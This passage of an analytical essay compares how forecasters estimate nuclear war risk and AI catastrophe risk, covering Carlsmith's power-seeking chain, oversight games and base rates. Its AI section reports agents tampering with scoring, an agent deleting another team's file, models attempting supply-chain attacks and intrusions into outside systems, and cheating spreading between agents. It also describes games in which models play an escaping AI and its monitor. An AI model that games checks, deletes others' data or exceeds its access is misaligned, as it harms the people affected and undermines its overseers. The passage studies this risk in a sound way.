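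A listener learns more from "10 percent" than from "a serious possibility", but mostly about what the speaker believes. Such numbers are most useful to people answering the same question. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the funder Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of a report on AI risk to give rough probabilities instead of words like "plausible" and "significant risk". Since the reviewers were judging the same claims, their answers could show which claim they disagreed about.

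A minister who hears only that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 20 percent learns much less. Alexander compares this to hearing that climatologists believe in global warming, because she learns that an expert has found some arguments convincing and can go and read them. Hickman herself says that the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less to policymakers than the warning signs forecasters identify along the way. This concedes a lot to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main target was the use of those estimates in policy.

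### Carlsmith's six steps

The report that Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst there. He estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070. He counts this as an existential catastrophe, whether or not people died out, because it would ruin humanity's long-term prospects. Like Hellman with Cuba, he broke the event into steps. Each of his six steps has a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. The last row of this table combines three of the steps and gives their joint probability, calculated from his total.

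| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build, at a feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
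| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage; they permanently disempower nearly everyone; this is an existential catastrophe | about 25% for all three | about 5% |

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that calling a probability subjective spares the forecaster from explaining it, but Carlsmith does explain his. For example, he gives the second step a probability of 80 percent, and his main reason for doubt is that collections of specialised systems might do the work without any of them planning or understanding much about power. A reader who finds that far-fetched can raise the 80 percent and keep Carlsmith's other estimates.

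The probability assigned to each step is still a guess. Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable", and says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for worrying about it. Small differences at each step also compound. His six probabilities multiply to about 5 percent, the same result as six steps at about 61 percent each. Six steps at 80 percent would give 26 percent, and six at 40 percent would give 0.4 percent.

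Other critics think the method itself lowers the estimate. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the overall probability. Nate Silver's six-stage forecast for Donald Trump is an example.

People may also fail to adjust each step's probability enough for the steps before it. Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90 percent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Taken alone, each step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5 percent. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the second step has an 82 percent chance, and if that happens too, the third has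 an 89 percent chance. The correct product is 36.5 percent, nearly three times as high. Multiplying works only if each estimate takes into account what the person would learn if the earlier steps happened.

Carlsmith anticipated both problems and added a version with only three steps. It also gives about 5 percent, but this is weak reassurance, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions. Soares gave the same three steps probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. The number of steps can't explain such a large gap. Soares expects AI to arrive sooner than Carlsmith does, and thinks it will be much harder to make safe.

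Soares suggests that anyone who lists the things that must go wrong for a catastrophe should also list the things that must go right for survival. This can reverse the bias. If survival needs six things and each gets 50 percent, the chance of survival is 1.6 percent and catastrophe looks almost certain. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive without everything on such a list. For instance, if the problem is easy, even researchers who are not very competent could solve it. He says that a catastrophe could likewise happen without all six steps on his own list, so his figure is a lower bound. According to a comment on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he thought the missing routes might add a percentage point or two. The commenter was more struck that 5 percent implies 95 percent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

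Carlsmith had fewer past events to count than Hellman, because in 2021 nobody had seen even the first of his steps. But nuclear crises begin and end, whereas once people can build a dangerous kind of AI, they will probably remain able to. Converting Carlsmith's 5 percent into a steady annual probability therefore makes little sense, and his estimate should change as steps occur. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain but keeps his other estimates would get a total of about 10 percent.

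Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Later work has partly shifted from multiplying his steps to looking for evidence about them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns them into claims that researchers can test on real systems, such as the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. His fourth step would also be hard to miss, since it involves a trillion dollars of damage. But Soares does not expect to see that step without the full catastrophe following, because he thinks an AI able to do so much damage could probably cause the rest. The most informative step would then come too late to help.

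### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate, rather than guess, the probability that people will lose control of an AI superior to humans in every respect. "They have to calculate the percentage," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He and three students call this probability the "Compton constant" in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They named it after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who had to consider whether the first atomic test, in July 1945, might set the atmosphere on fire.

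In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy they released might make others fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, told Horgan in an interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he had worked on the problem and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely", and that a colleague, Emil Konopinski, later confirmed this with much better calculations.

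The physicists could do this because they had a theory of ignition. Fusion spreads through air only if it adds energy to the newly heated air faster than that air radiates it away. The Los Alamos scientists found that the losses always exceed the gains, according to a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Bethe (1946) explained part of the reasoning to the public. An atomic bomb heats the air or water around it to roughly 1 million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million, and even there hydrogen takes billions of years to burn. Stars also contain the elements common in air and water, and would have used them up if those elements reacted easily. Bethe treated the stars only as supporting evidence and relied mainly on a theory of nuclear reactions that experiments had always confirmed, applied at lower energies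 than physicists normally used in the laboratory. He warned that extending the theory to higher energies would be much riskier, because new phenomena were certain to appear there.

This calculation produced a margin of safety, not a probability, and a chance of disaster remained only if the physics was wrong. The probability now attributed to Compton comes from an interview he gave to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959, and sources report it differently. The Guardian gives slightly less than one in three million, while Engels and colleagues give less than three in 100,000, which is ninety times as high. In the passage that Inside Science quotes, Buck gives roughly three in one million as the highest risk Compton would have accepted, not as his estimate of the risk. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.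 The example Tegmark wants companies to follow may therefore never have included a calculated probability.

AI researchers have no equivalent of the balance between fusion and radiation. In its place, Engels and colleagues measure how often a weaker AI system manages to oversee a stronger one in four games. In one, a model hides a flaw in a computer program and another inspects the code. In another, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a company while a second plays the monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides who won. The other two are a debate before a judge and the party game Mafia. From the results they give each model a rating as overseer, G, and as opponent, H, using the formula for rating chess players:

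P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The overseer has a 50 percent chance of success when the ratings are equal and a 9 percent chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers fit lines showing how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, and use them to study oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks one that is stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so they multiply the probabilities and look for the best number of stages. When the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimate success rates of 9.4 percent in the escape game, 10 percent for hidden flaws and 13.5 percent in Mafia. The rate for debate is 51.7 percent, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

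Tegmark told the Guardian that he had found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. This is close to the failure rates in two of the games, but the games cannot support a claim about the world. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that acting out an escape is very different from escaping. In the game with hidden flaws, more capable models won more often because more of their flaws worked, and their working flaws were no harder to detect, so the game measures something other than deception. Engels and colleagues are also extending lines fitted to a few games to systems more capable than any they tested, whereas Bethe was extending a tested theory to lower energies.

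They call the work a first step and think games closer to real AI training could one day yield an estimate of the constant. They also show that one figure would not be enough, because the risk grows with the number of attempts at control. If each attempt fails with probability p, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for n years without nuclear war. At p = 10 percent, the chance falls below half at the seventh attempt. That could take seven months or seventy years, depending on how often companies build a system that needs a new attempt. A government could therefore lower the danger by slowing the rate of attempts, even without knowing p.

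*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Tegmark helped to produce, suggests research into measuring the reliability of this kind of staged oversight. The theory is still missing. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of runaway AI progress published in October, models a race between AI capabilities and the ability to oversee them. A company that devotes a constant share of its research to oversight can still fall behind if discoveries about oversight become harder to make. The study recommends measuring how quickly that happens, as well as how much companies spend. But it treats the ratio of oversight to capability as a measure of safety and calls this "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment", whereas Bethe could rely on established physics for the corresponding link between heat and ignition.

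### Reactor methods for AI

A less ambitious approach is to adapt the probabilistic risk assessment that engineers use for reactors, rather than attempt a single calculation. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method needs adapting. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can divide a modern AI system this way. Its behaviour may also change when its developer retrains it, and it may fail in ways its designers never thought of. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

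In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, assessors start from the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. For each path they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each typically an order of magnitude wide, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The systematic search is an attempt to meet the National Academies' demand for an "in principle complete" account of the routes to disaster, though Wisakanto and colleagues accept that some risks will be impossible to foresee and advise leaving a margin for them.

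Assessors can base more of their estimate on tests for some harms than for others. To estimate how likely an AI system is to gain access to private data, they can list the possible methods of attack and test how often the system succeeds with them. For a path that ends in the loss of human control, they may be able to test the first few steps, but they have to rely on judgment for the rest. Giving the estimates as ranges at least shows how imprecise they are. If a path has a likelihood of 0.01 to 0.1 percent and would kill between 1 million and 10 million people, the expected number of deaths is between 100 and 10,000.

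Even a range that wide is enough to make some decisions. Engels and colleagues note that American regulators want the chance of damage to a reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose a regulator set the same limit for catastrophes caused by an AI system, and assessors put the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year. The system would fail even if their estimate were nearly ten times too high. If they instead put the risk at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the system would pass, but it should have failed if their estimate was ten times too low. Before approving a system, a regulator therefore has to know how wrong the assessors' judgments could be, and no test can yet establish this for the last steps on the way to catastrophe.

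## Whether there is a base rate for an event that has not happened

A base rate is how often events of some kind have happened, and forecasters usually start from one. No state used a nuclear weapon in war between 1946 and 2025, so a simple count gives a rate of zero, as it did for fatal Concorde crashes until July 2000. Hardly anyone believes the risk is zero, but we can still learn something about it from eighty years without such use.

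### Eighty quiet years

It is easiest to work out which rates the record excludes. If the annual probability of nuclear use is a constant p and the years are independent, the chance of eighty quiet years is (1 − p)⁸⁰. That comes to 45 percent if p is 1 percent, but only about 1 in 4,600 if p is 10 percent. Statisticians conventionally reject any rate that would have given the observed record less than a 5 percent chance. The highest rate they would keep is therefore the solution of

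(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05

which is 3.7 percent a year. This is a limit, not a forecast. A rate of 3.7 percent would have produced so long a peace one time in twenty, and any lower rate would have produced it more often.

There is no matching lower limit, because the lower the rate, the better it fits a record in which the event has never happened. Hellman therefore had to support his own lower limit with a judgment about how often crises end in war.

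To get a single figure out of the zeros, a statistician has to specify what she believed before she saw them. Pierre-Simon Laplace, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, supposed that every rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely at the start. If she weights each rate by how well it predicts the record and takes the average, her estimate after s events in n trials is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

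For eighty years without nuclear use, that is 1/82, or 1.2 percent a year. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear war and one without. Harold Jeffreys, a twentieth-century British statistician, proposed a starting belief that gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 100 percent. Its advantage is that people who measure the same rate on different scales reach the same conclusion. In effect, it adds half a year with a war and half a year without, so the estimate is 0.5/81, or 0.6 percent a year.

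Someone else might be unsure even of the rate's order of magnitude, and think it as likely to lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between 10 and 100 percent. If she spreads her belief evenly over every order of magnitude from one in a million to 100 percent, her estimate after the same eighty years is about 0.14 percent.

All three starting points are meant to express ignorance, yet the highest estimate they produce is nearly nine times the lowest. Even after 10,000 quiet years, Laplace's figure would still be twice Jeffreys's. But if there had been eight nuclear wars in eighty years, Laplace's rule would give 11.0 percent and Jeffreys's 10.5, so the choice would hardly matter. Podvig and Stein are right that an estimate needs events, although the quiet years rule out the higher rates.

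Forecasters use Laplace's rule anyway. Nuño Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, applied it to the years 1953 to 2022 in a model attached to the group's March 2022 forecast. He got 1/71, or 1.4 percent a year, and then halved the monthly equivalent, commenting that "Laplace tends to overestimate stuff".

There is some reason to agree with him. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2, so someone who applied it in January 1946 would have put the chance of nuclear war that year at 1/2, and the chance of the next eighty years passing without one at only 1 in 81. The space shuttle's record provides a rough check. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a fatal accident before Challenger broke up in January 1986, and the rule would have given that flight a 1 in 26 chance of disaster. Over the whole programme, two of 135 flights ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68. The rule's estimate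 was two to three times too high, but still much better than an estimate of zero.

Another problem is that a nuclear war that killed everybody would leave nobody to record it, so any historian who looks back will find no such war, however dangerous the period was. If there were a thousand planets like ours, half with a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction by nuclear war and half with a 3 percent risk, about 460 of the safer planets and 44 of the more dangerous ones would still have people after eighty years. All of those people would look back on eighty years without such a war. One conclusion is that survivors can learn nothing from the record, since they would see the same one on either kind of planet. Another is that a survivor probably lives on a safer planet, because 91 percent of the surviving planets are safer ones.

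The choice between these conclusions matters less for nuclear war than it might seem, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them. If a state had used one tactical weapon in 1973, historians would know. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is therefore good evidence about the probability of limited use, though it is less reliable for wars that few people would have survived.

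### Close calls

Hellman compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Sixty-six tails in a row make it hard to estimate the chance of heads, but he thinks we can learn more by looking at how the coin moved on each toss, including whether it teetered before landing on tails.

A commenter on Scoblic's 2022 review of Samotsvety's forecast tried this with a list of 16 nuclear close calls, counting from 1953 to 2022. The method is to apply Laplace's rule twice. The chance of a close call in a given year is (16 + 1)/(69 + 2), or 24 percent. None of the 16 led to a nuclear detonation, so the chance that the next one will is 1/(16 + 2), or 5.6 percent. Multiplying gives 1.3 percent a year. (The commenter got 1.4, because of a small slip in the second figure.)

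This looks like independent support for Sempere's 1.4 percent, but it isn't. With k close calls, the answer is

(k + 1)/71 × 1/(k + 2)

and k almost cancels out. If we count only Steward's three crises, we get 1.1 percent. If we count 59, about as many postwar incidents as Baum and colleagues collected, we get 1.4 percent. However long the list, the result cannot rise above 1/71, which is what Laplace's rule gives without any close calls. Each new entry makes close calls look more frequent, but it also makes them look less dangerous, because it too ended without a war.

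To learn anything from close calls, an analyst needs a separate estimate of how dangerous each one was. The statistician Spencer Graves proposes choosing a list of incidents, modelling the time between them, and judging how likely a repetition of each would be to lead to nuclear war. When someone called that last step rank speculation, he replied that refusing to speculate in practice means treating the probability as negligible. That is too strong, because people can take precautions without a figure, but Graves is right that an estimate requires some such judgment.

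An estimate based on close calls depends heavily on which incidents are counted and the chance of war assigned to each. Sixteen close calls in 69 years, each with a 10 percent chance of war, imply a risk of about 2.3 percent a year. Three in the same period, each with a 1 percent chance, imply about 0.04 percent. If 59 incidents had each carried a 10 percent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 1 in 500, so a long list is believable only if most of the incidents on it were not very dangerous.

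People can also read the same incident in opposite ways. In 1995 a weather rocket flew a path similar to that of an American submarine-launched missile. Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase opened, but waited until it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Another participant in the discussion under Scoblic's review took this as a sign of fragility, because Russia was on good terms with the West at the time and a leader who expected an attack might have launched. The commenter who had counted the 16 close calls was more hopeful about false alarms, arguing that early-warning systems used to be easier to fool and that governments now have a long history of alarms that turned out to be harmless, so a risk ten times lower than the calculated one "doesn't seem crazy".

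Laplace's rule gives every incident on the list the same weight, but to decide between these readings, an analyst would need to know what stopped each one. If a second check caught a false alarm that the first had missed, as its designers intended, that is evidence that the safeguards work. If only the temperament of the person in charge stopped it, the next person may behave differently. An incident should also count for less if engineers have since fixed its cause.

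### The chance of dying in London

Scoblic's dispute with Samotsvety shows that a forecast may depend very little on the base rate. In March 2022, the group estimated a Londoner's risk of dying in a nuclear attack within a month at 0.00241 percent. Scoblic estimated it at 0.037 percent, about fifteen times as high.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Scoblic's figure is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
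| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within the month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| A well-informed resident has not got out | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| A person still in central London dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |

Scoblic had stressed that nuclear war has no base rate, but he and the forecasters were fairly close on whether a nuclear war would start. They differed most on whether it would stay limited. Scoblic pointed out that strategists have argued about this since the Cold War began, with almost no data. He added that giving London an 18 percent chance of being hit means having 82 percent confidence that it would escape. He thought even odds would be reasonable, then went higher because each side would have an incentive to strike before it lost its weapons.

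Samotsvety and Scoblic were partly answering different questions about evacuation. Samotsvety had in mind readers who would leave at the early warning signs, while Scoblic was thinking of people trying to get out after nuclear weapons had begun to explode in Europe. Replacing Scoblic's 70 percent with Samotsvety's 25 percent lowers his result to about 0.013 percent, or 132 micromorts, not far above the highest of the eight forecasts that Samotsvety had combined. These ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts. Leaving out the highest and lowest forecasts raised the combined figure from 3.1 to 24 micromorts, a factor of nearly eight.

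Even the small gap on the first step came from different judgments about how the risk had changed since the Cold War, not from counting. Both sides referred to Luisa Rodriguez's pooled estimate of 0.38 percent a year for a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. Samotsvety thought this was too high for the years since the Cold War, because governments had learned from close calls and had new ways to calm a crisis. Scoblic replied that the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the group's example of a new method, dated from 1963. Most of the arms control agreements between the two countries had since collapsed, so he raised the figure to 0.65 percent. Laplace's rule can't settle this disagreement, because it counts 1965 and 2021 equally, as years without a nuclear exchange.

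Sempere and his colleague Misha Yagudin nevertheless doubted that nuclear war involves Knightian uncertainty, saying that one could start with Laplace's rule or slightly more complicated methods. Scoblic answered that Knight was describing the absence of "statistics of past experience", and that nuclear war is close to the definitive example. The history is too short to check whether a model of the risk works. He asked whether anyone had tested such methods on other rare events.

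Scoblic has the stronger argument. Laplace's rule gives an answer even for events about which we have no evidence, so getting one for nuclear war doesn't show that the odds can be calculated. But eighty years without a nuclear war are some statistical evidence, enough to exclude a rate of 10 percent a year. The uncertainty is Knightian only for rates below a few percent a year.

Scoblic's complaint about the forecasters' four equally likely outcomes also applies to the rule, because giving equal weight to each percentage point is no more neutral than giving equal weight to each order of magnitude. The forecasters did not offer a way to choose between such divisions.

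Scoblic had reached his own figure for the first step by splitting it in two. He gave NATO and Russia a 5 percent chance of fighting a conventional war within the year, and gave such a war a 25 percent chance of turning nuclear, after informally asking several experts. In their CNN article a few months later, Scoblic and Mandel kept the 5 percent but deliberately assumed nearly the worst by raising the 25 percent to 95. They multiplied these by a 50 percent chance that the war would then spread to NATO's cities, and got 2.4 percent. With Scoblic's earlier 25 percent, they would have got 0.6 percent.

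This is a sensible way to treat steps that nobody knows much about. Even if both later steps were certain, the total could not exceed 5 percent, so the conclusion that a strike on NATO's cities was "highly unlikely" depends only on the chance of a conventional war. There is at least some history for estimating that chance, since American and Russian forces have nearly always avoided fighting each other. But a reader who sees only the 2.4 percent will probably take it for a best guess, when Scoblic's own best guesses implied a much lower figure.

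### Whether the risk can keep falling

So far the calculations have assumed that the annual risk is constant. Nye thinks this assumption has misled people into believing that nuclear war is inevitable. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a mathematical certainty within a decade. Some advocates of abolition compare the risk to a coin that must come up heads if people toss it often enough. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, answers that human interactions are more like loaded dice, because one throw can change the odds on the next. He argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 precisely because it had been more likely in 1962, and the crisis had taught or terrified the leaders. (He also overstates the case he is attacking. A 1 percent risk every forty years comes to 87 percent after 8,000 years, not 99.)

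Nye quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. Suppose the risk is 1 percent this year, and states manage to cut it each year to 80 percent of what it was the year before. The risks for all future years then add up to

1% + 0.8% + 0.64% + … = 1% / (1 − 0.8) = 5%

and the chance that nuclear war ever happens is just under that. At a constant 1 percent, the total would pass 5 percent in the sixth year.

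Garwin's assumption is very demanding, since fifty years of such cuts would bring the annual risk down to about 1 in 7 million. If the cuts stopped after ten years, with the risk at about 0.1 percent, the chance of nuclear war over the century would be roughly 13 percent and still rising. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, even a very low annual likelihood makes nuclear war nearly certain over enough years if it is "nondecreasing". Garwin avoids that conclusion only by assuming that the likelihood keeps falling.

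Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, denies that states can keep the risk low indefinitely, though he does not mention Garwin's calculation. For deterrence to last, every part of it would have to work everywhere, without fail, for the rest of history. He accepts that people have some control over the risk, but they also have some control over pandemics and still can't avoid them for ever. He compares nuclear peace to air travel, where a safe landing depends mostly on skill but partly on luck, and even a well-run airline can't expect its luck to hold for ever.

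Rendall also gives a reason to think that quiet years may increase the danger. As the space shuttle completed one flight after another, NASA officials became more relaxed about small flaws in its design. If leaders respond to quiet decades in the same way, the danger will rise while estimates based on Laplace's rule fall. Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks the danger is already rising. In *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), she points to nine entangled arsenals, early-warning systems that may be vulnerable to cyberattack, and missiles so fast that leaders would have only minutes to respond. Nye's dice analogy also allows for rising danger, since a first nuclear strike might make a second more likely, even though a frightening year might make the next one safer.

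One objection to Rendall is that if any risk above zero must eventually come true, nuclear war seems inevitable whatever we do. He answers that nuclear weapons need not be a threat for ever. If states can keep the risk low enough for a few centuries, a stable peace may spread, some invention may make the weapons irrelevant, or people may settle safely on other planets.

But this answer leaves Garwin's mathematical point intact, because it assumes that the annual risk can fall far enough to keep the cumulative risk below certainty. Rendall and Nye disagree about whether that can happen while states still rely on deterrence. Rendall thinks it would take radical changes in international relations, which amounts to saying that deterrence has a minimum risk. We can't tell from eighty years without nuclear war whether there is such a minimum, because that record is compatible with both a steady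 annual risk of 1 percent and a risk that was high in 1962 and has been falling since.

### Failure rates of AI systems

For human extinction or permanent loss of control caused by AI, it is unclear even when to start counting the years without a catastrophe. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1.4 percent a year if we count the seventy years since researchers founded the field in 1956, and 17 percent if we count the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neither figure means much, because each year's systems can do things that the previous year's could not.

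AI has instead produced many smaller failures. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with whatever scores their work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and lists the results under "loss of control". The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

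These are real frequencies, from tests that anyone with the same scenarios could repeat. But to turn them into a rate of catastrophe, we would also need the chance that a cheat leads to one, which is the same problem we had with the 16 close calls. Suppose AI agents have cheated a billion times without causing a catastrophe. Laplace's rule then gives the next cheat about a one in a billion chance of causing one. If we multiply that by the number of cheats in a year, the billion cancels, and we get the same estimate as we would from the number of years without a catastrophe alone. The nuclear close calls at least resembled the start of a nuclear war, whereas it is hard to imagine how deleting a file from a shared store could have led to human extinction.

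People usually care about small failures because they see them as a sign of larger problems in settings with higher stakes, as in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. There is some evidence for this. According to InternetUA (2026), Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But we can't infer from this how much more dangerous a cheating rate of 8 percent is than one of 0.8 percent. A developer could cut its model's rate tenfold by training away the cheats that testers notice, which might leave the ones they don't. Nobody has a theory that links small cheats to large ones, as astronomers have for small and large asteroid impacts.

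The measured rates also depend on who measures them. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on hacking puzzles and found that 37.1 percent of their apparent successes involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. When he warned the models that they would fail if they broke the rules, their cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own counts of cases as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some.

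The formulas for nuclear war assumed a constant rate and independent trials, and neither assumption holds for AI agents. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments on teams of agents in which 33 percent cheated before seeing any teammate's work, but 94 percent cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. If three agents each cheated independently 33 percent of the time, all three would cheat in under 4 percent of cases. If the first cheated at that rate and the other two then copied it at the 94 percent rate, all three would cheat in 29 percent of cases. A company could likewise be wrong to assume independence if it multiplied the failure rates of several AI monitors to show that they would not all fail together.

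New models also change the rate. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than two of its predecessors when testers switched off its cyber safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI has also warned that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often.

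Real intrusions by AI models look more like the nuclear close calls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

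Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or one in every 47,000. After discovering a fourth that the search had missed, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which brought the rate to one in every 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 because Anthropic had added so many transcripts, many of them from tests unrelated to hacking, not because the models had become safer. A more useful rate would be how often a model attacked a real system when it had the opportunity, but neither total counts those opportunities. Public lists of incidents have the same weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and classes 121 as severe, but the reports are unverified, and it doesn't count the times when agents behaved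 well.

As with Yeltsin's briefcase, people can disagree about what the four intrusions reveal. The models were running without the cyber safeguards built into Anthropic's released models, so the incidents are no evidence of how often those safeguards fail. But in *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), Anthropic blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as its own lapse in security. Someone who thought such behaviour would be easy to train away should now be less confident, and might raise her estimate for the third step in Carlsmith's chain, which concerns how hard it is to build AI that won't seek power in unintended ways.

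She would still have no frequency for the later steps in the chain, so she would have to rely on expert opinion for them, as analysts of accidental nuclear war do.

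## How far experts disagree when they give numbers

James Acton came to think that officials should state their estimates of nuclear risk. In 2024, he and two colleagues, Kwong and Bartoux, set out to measure how far experts' estimates differ. They held three workshops for the Carnegie Endowment on U.S. crises with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 people who completed the exercise included forecasters with strong records and specialists in nuclear policy or in one of the three countries.

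### Five steps to all-out war

Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029, all of which had already killed 25 people. In one, North Korea fires at American and South Korean aircraft, and the allies destroy the missile battery. North Korea then bombards an air base where the United States is preparing to store nuclear warheads.

Acton and his colleagues divided escalation into six levels. Level 0 is the crisis itself. At level 1 another hundred people have died, at level 2 the adversary has put its nuclear forces on alert, and at level 3 it has used a nuclear weapon in the region. The United States uses one at level 4. At level 5 the adversary attacks an American state with nuclear weapons, which counted as all-out war. Participants had to estimate the chance of moving from each level to the next, and could add estimates for jumps over one or more levels. For someone who allows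 no jumps,

P(all-out war) = p₀₁ × p₁₂ × p₂₃ × p₃₄ × p₄₅

For one of the crises with China, estimates of the probability of all-out war ranged from about 9 percent to 1 in 10²¹, a difference of twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the highest estimate would imply an all-out war after about eleven seconds, and the lowest would imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

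Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps makes the gap look larger than it is. Five steps at 62 percent each come to 9 percent, and five steps at 1 in 16,000 each come to 1 in 10²¹, so the two people could have differed by four orders of magnitude at each step. Acton and his colleagues also accept that 1 in 10¹⁰ and 1 in 10¹⁵ probably both mean that the person does not believe it will happen. But they think the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion is real, because it could separate someone who sees a 10 percent chance at each of five steps from someone who sees 1 percent.

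The experts' estimates varied too widely to support the comparisons a government would most like to make. The organisers had hoped to learn whether a crisis with North Korea is more dangerous than one with China or Russia, and whether a leadership struggle is more dangerous than an external dispute. No difference was close to statistically significant. The organisers now regret giving each workshop a different adversary, because it meant no two groups considered the same crises.

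Expertise made no difference to how likely people thought escalation was, but the question had no time limit. Nuclear specialists generally expected a war to unfold quickly, while most forecasters expected it to take longer and said they would have given lower probabilities if the question had covered only one year. With a time limit, the two groups might have disagreed.

### Confidence about the route

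In discussion, many participants stressed how hard it is to foresee the course of a crisis, but their estimates implied much more confidence. Escalation can pass through or skip each of the four levels between the crisis and level 5, which makes sixteen possible routes. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.0625. On average, the participants' estimates implied a probability of 0.70 to 0.75 that an all-out war would follow the route they thought most likely. To be that confident, a person would have to be about 92 percent sure, for each of the four levels, whether escalation would pass through it or skip it.

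The participants were confident about different routes of escalation. In every crisis, the dozen or so people who considered it chose at least five different routes as the most likely, and in one crisis they chose eight. In a North Korean crisis, one participant gave a probability of 0.99999 to escalation straight to a nuclear attack on an American state, while another was certain that escalation would pass through every level.

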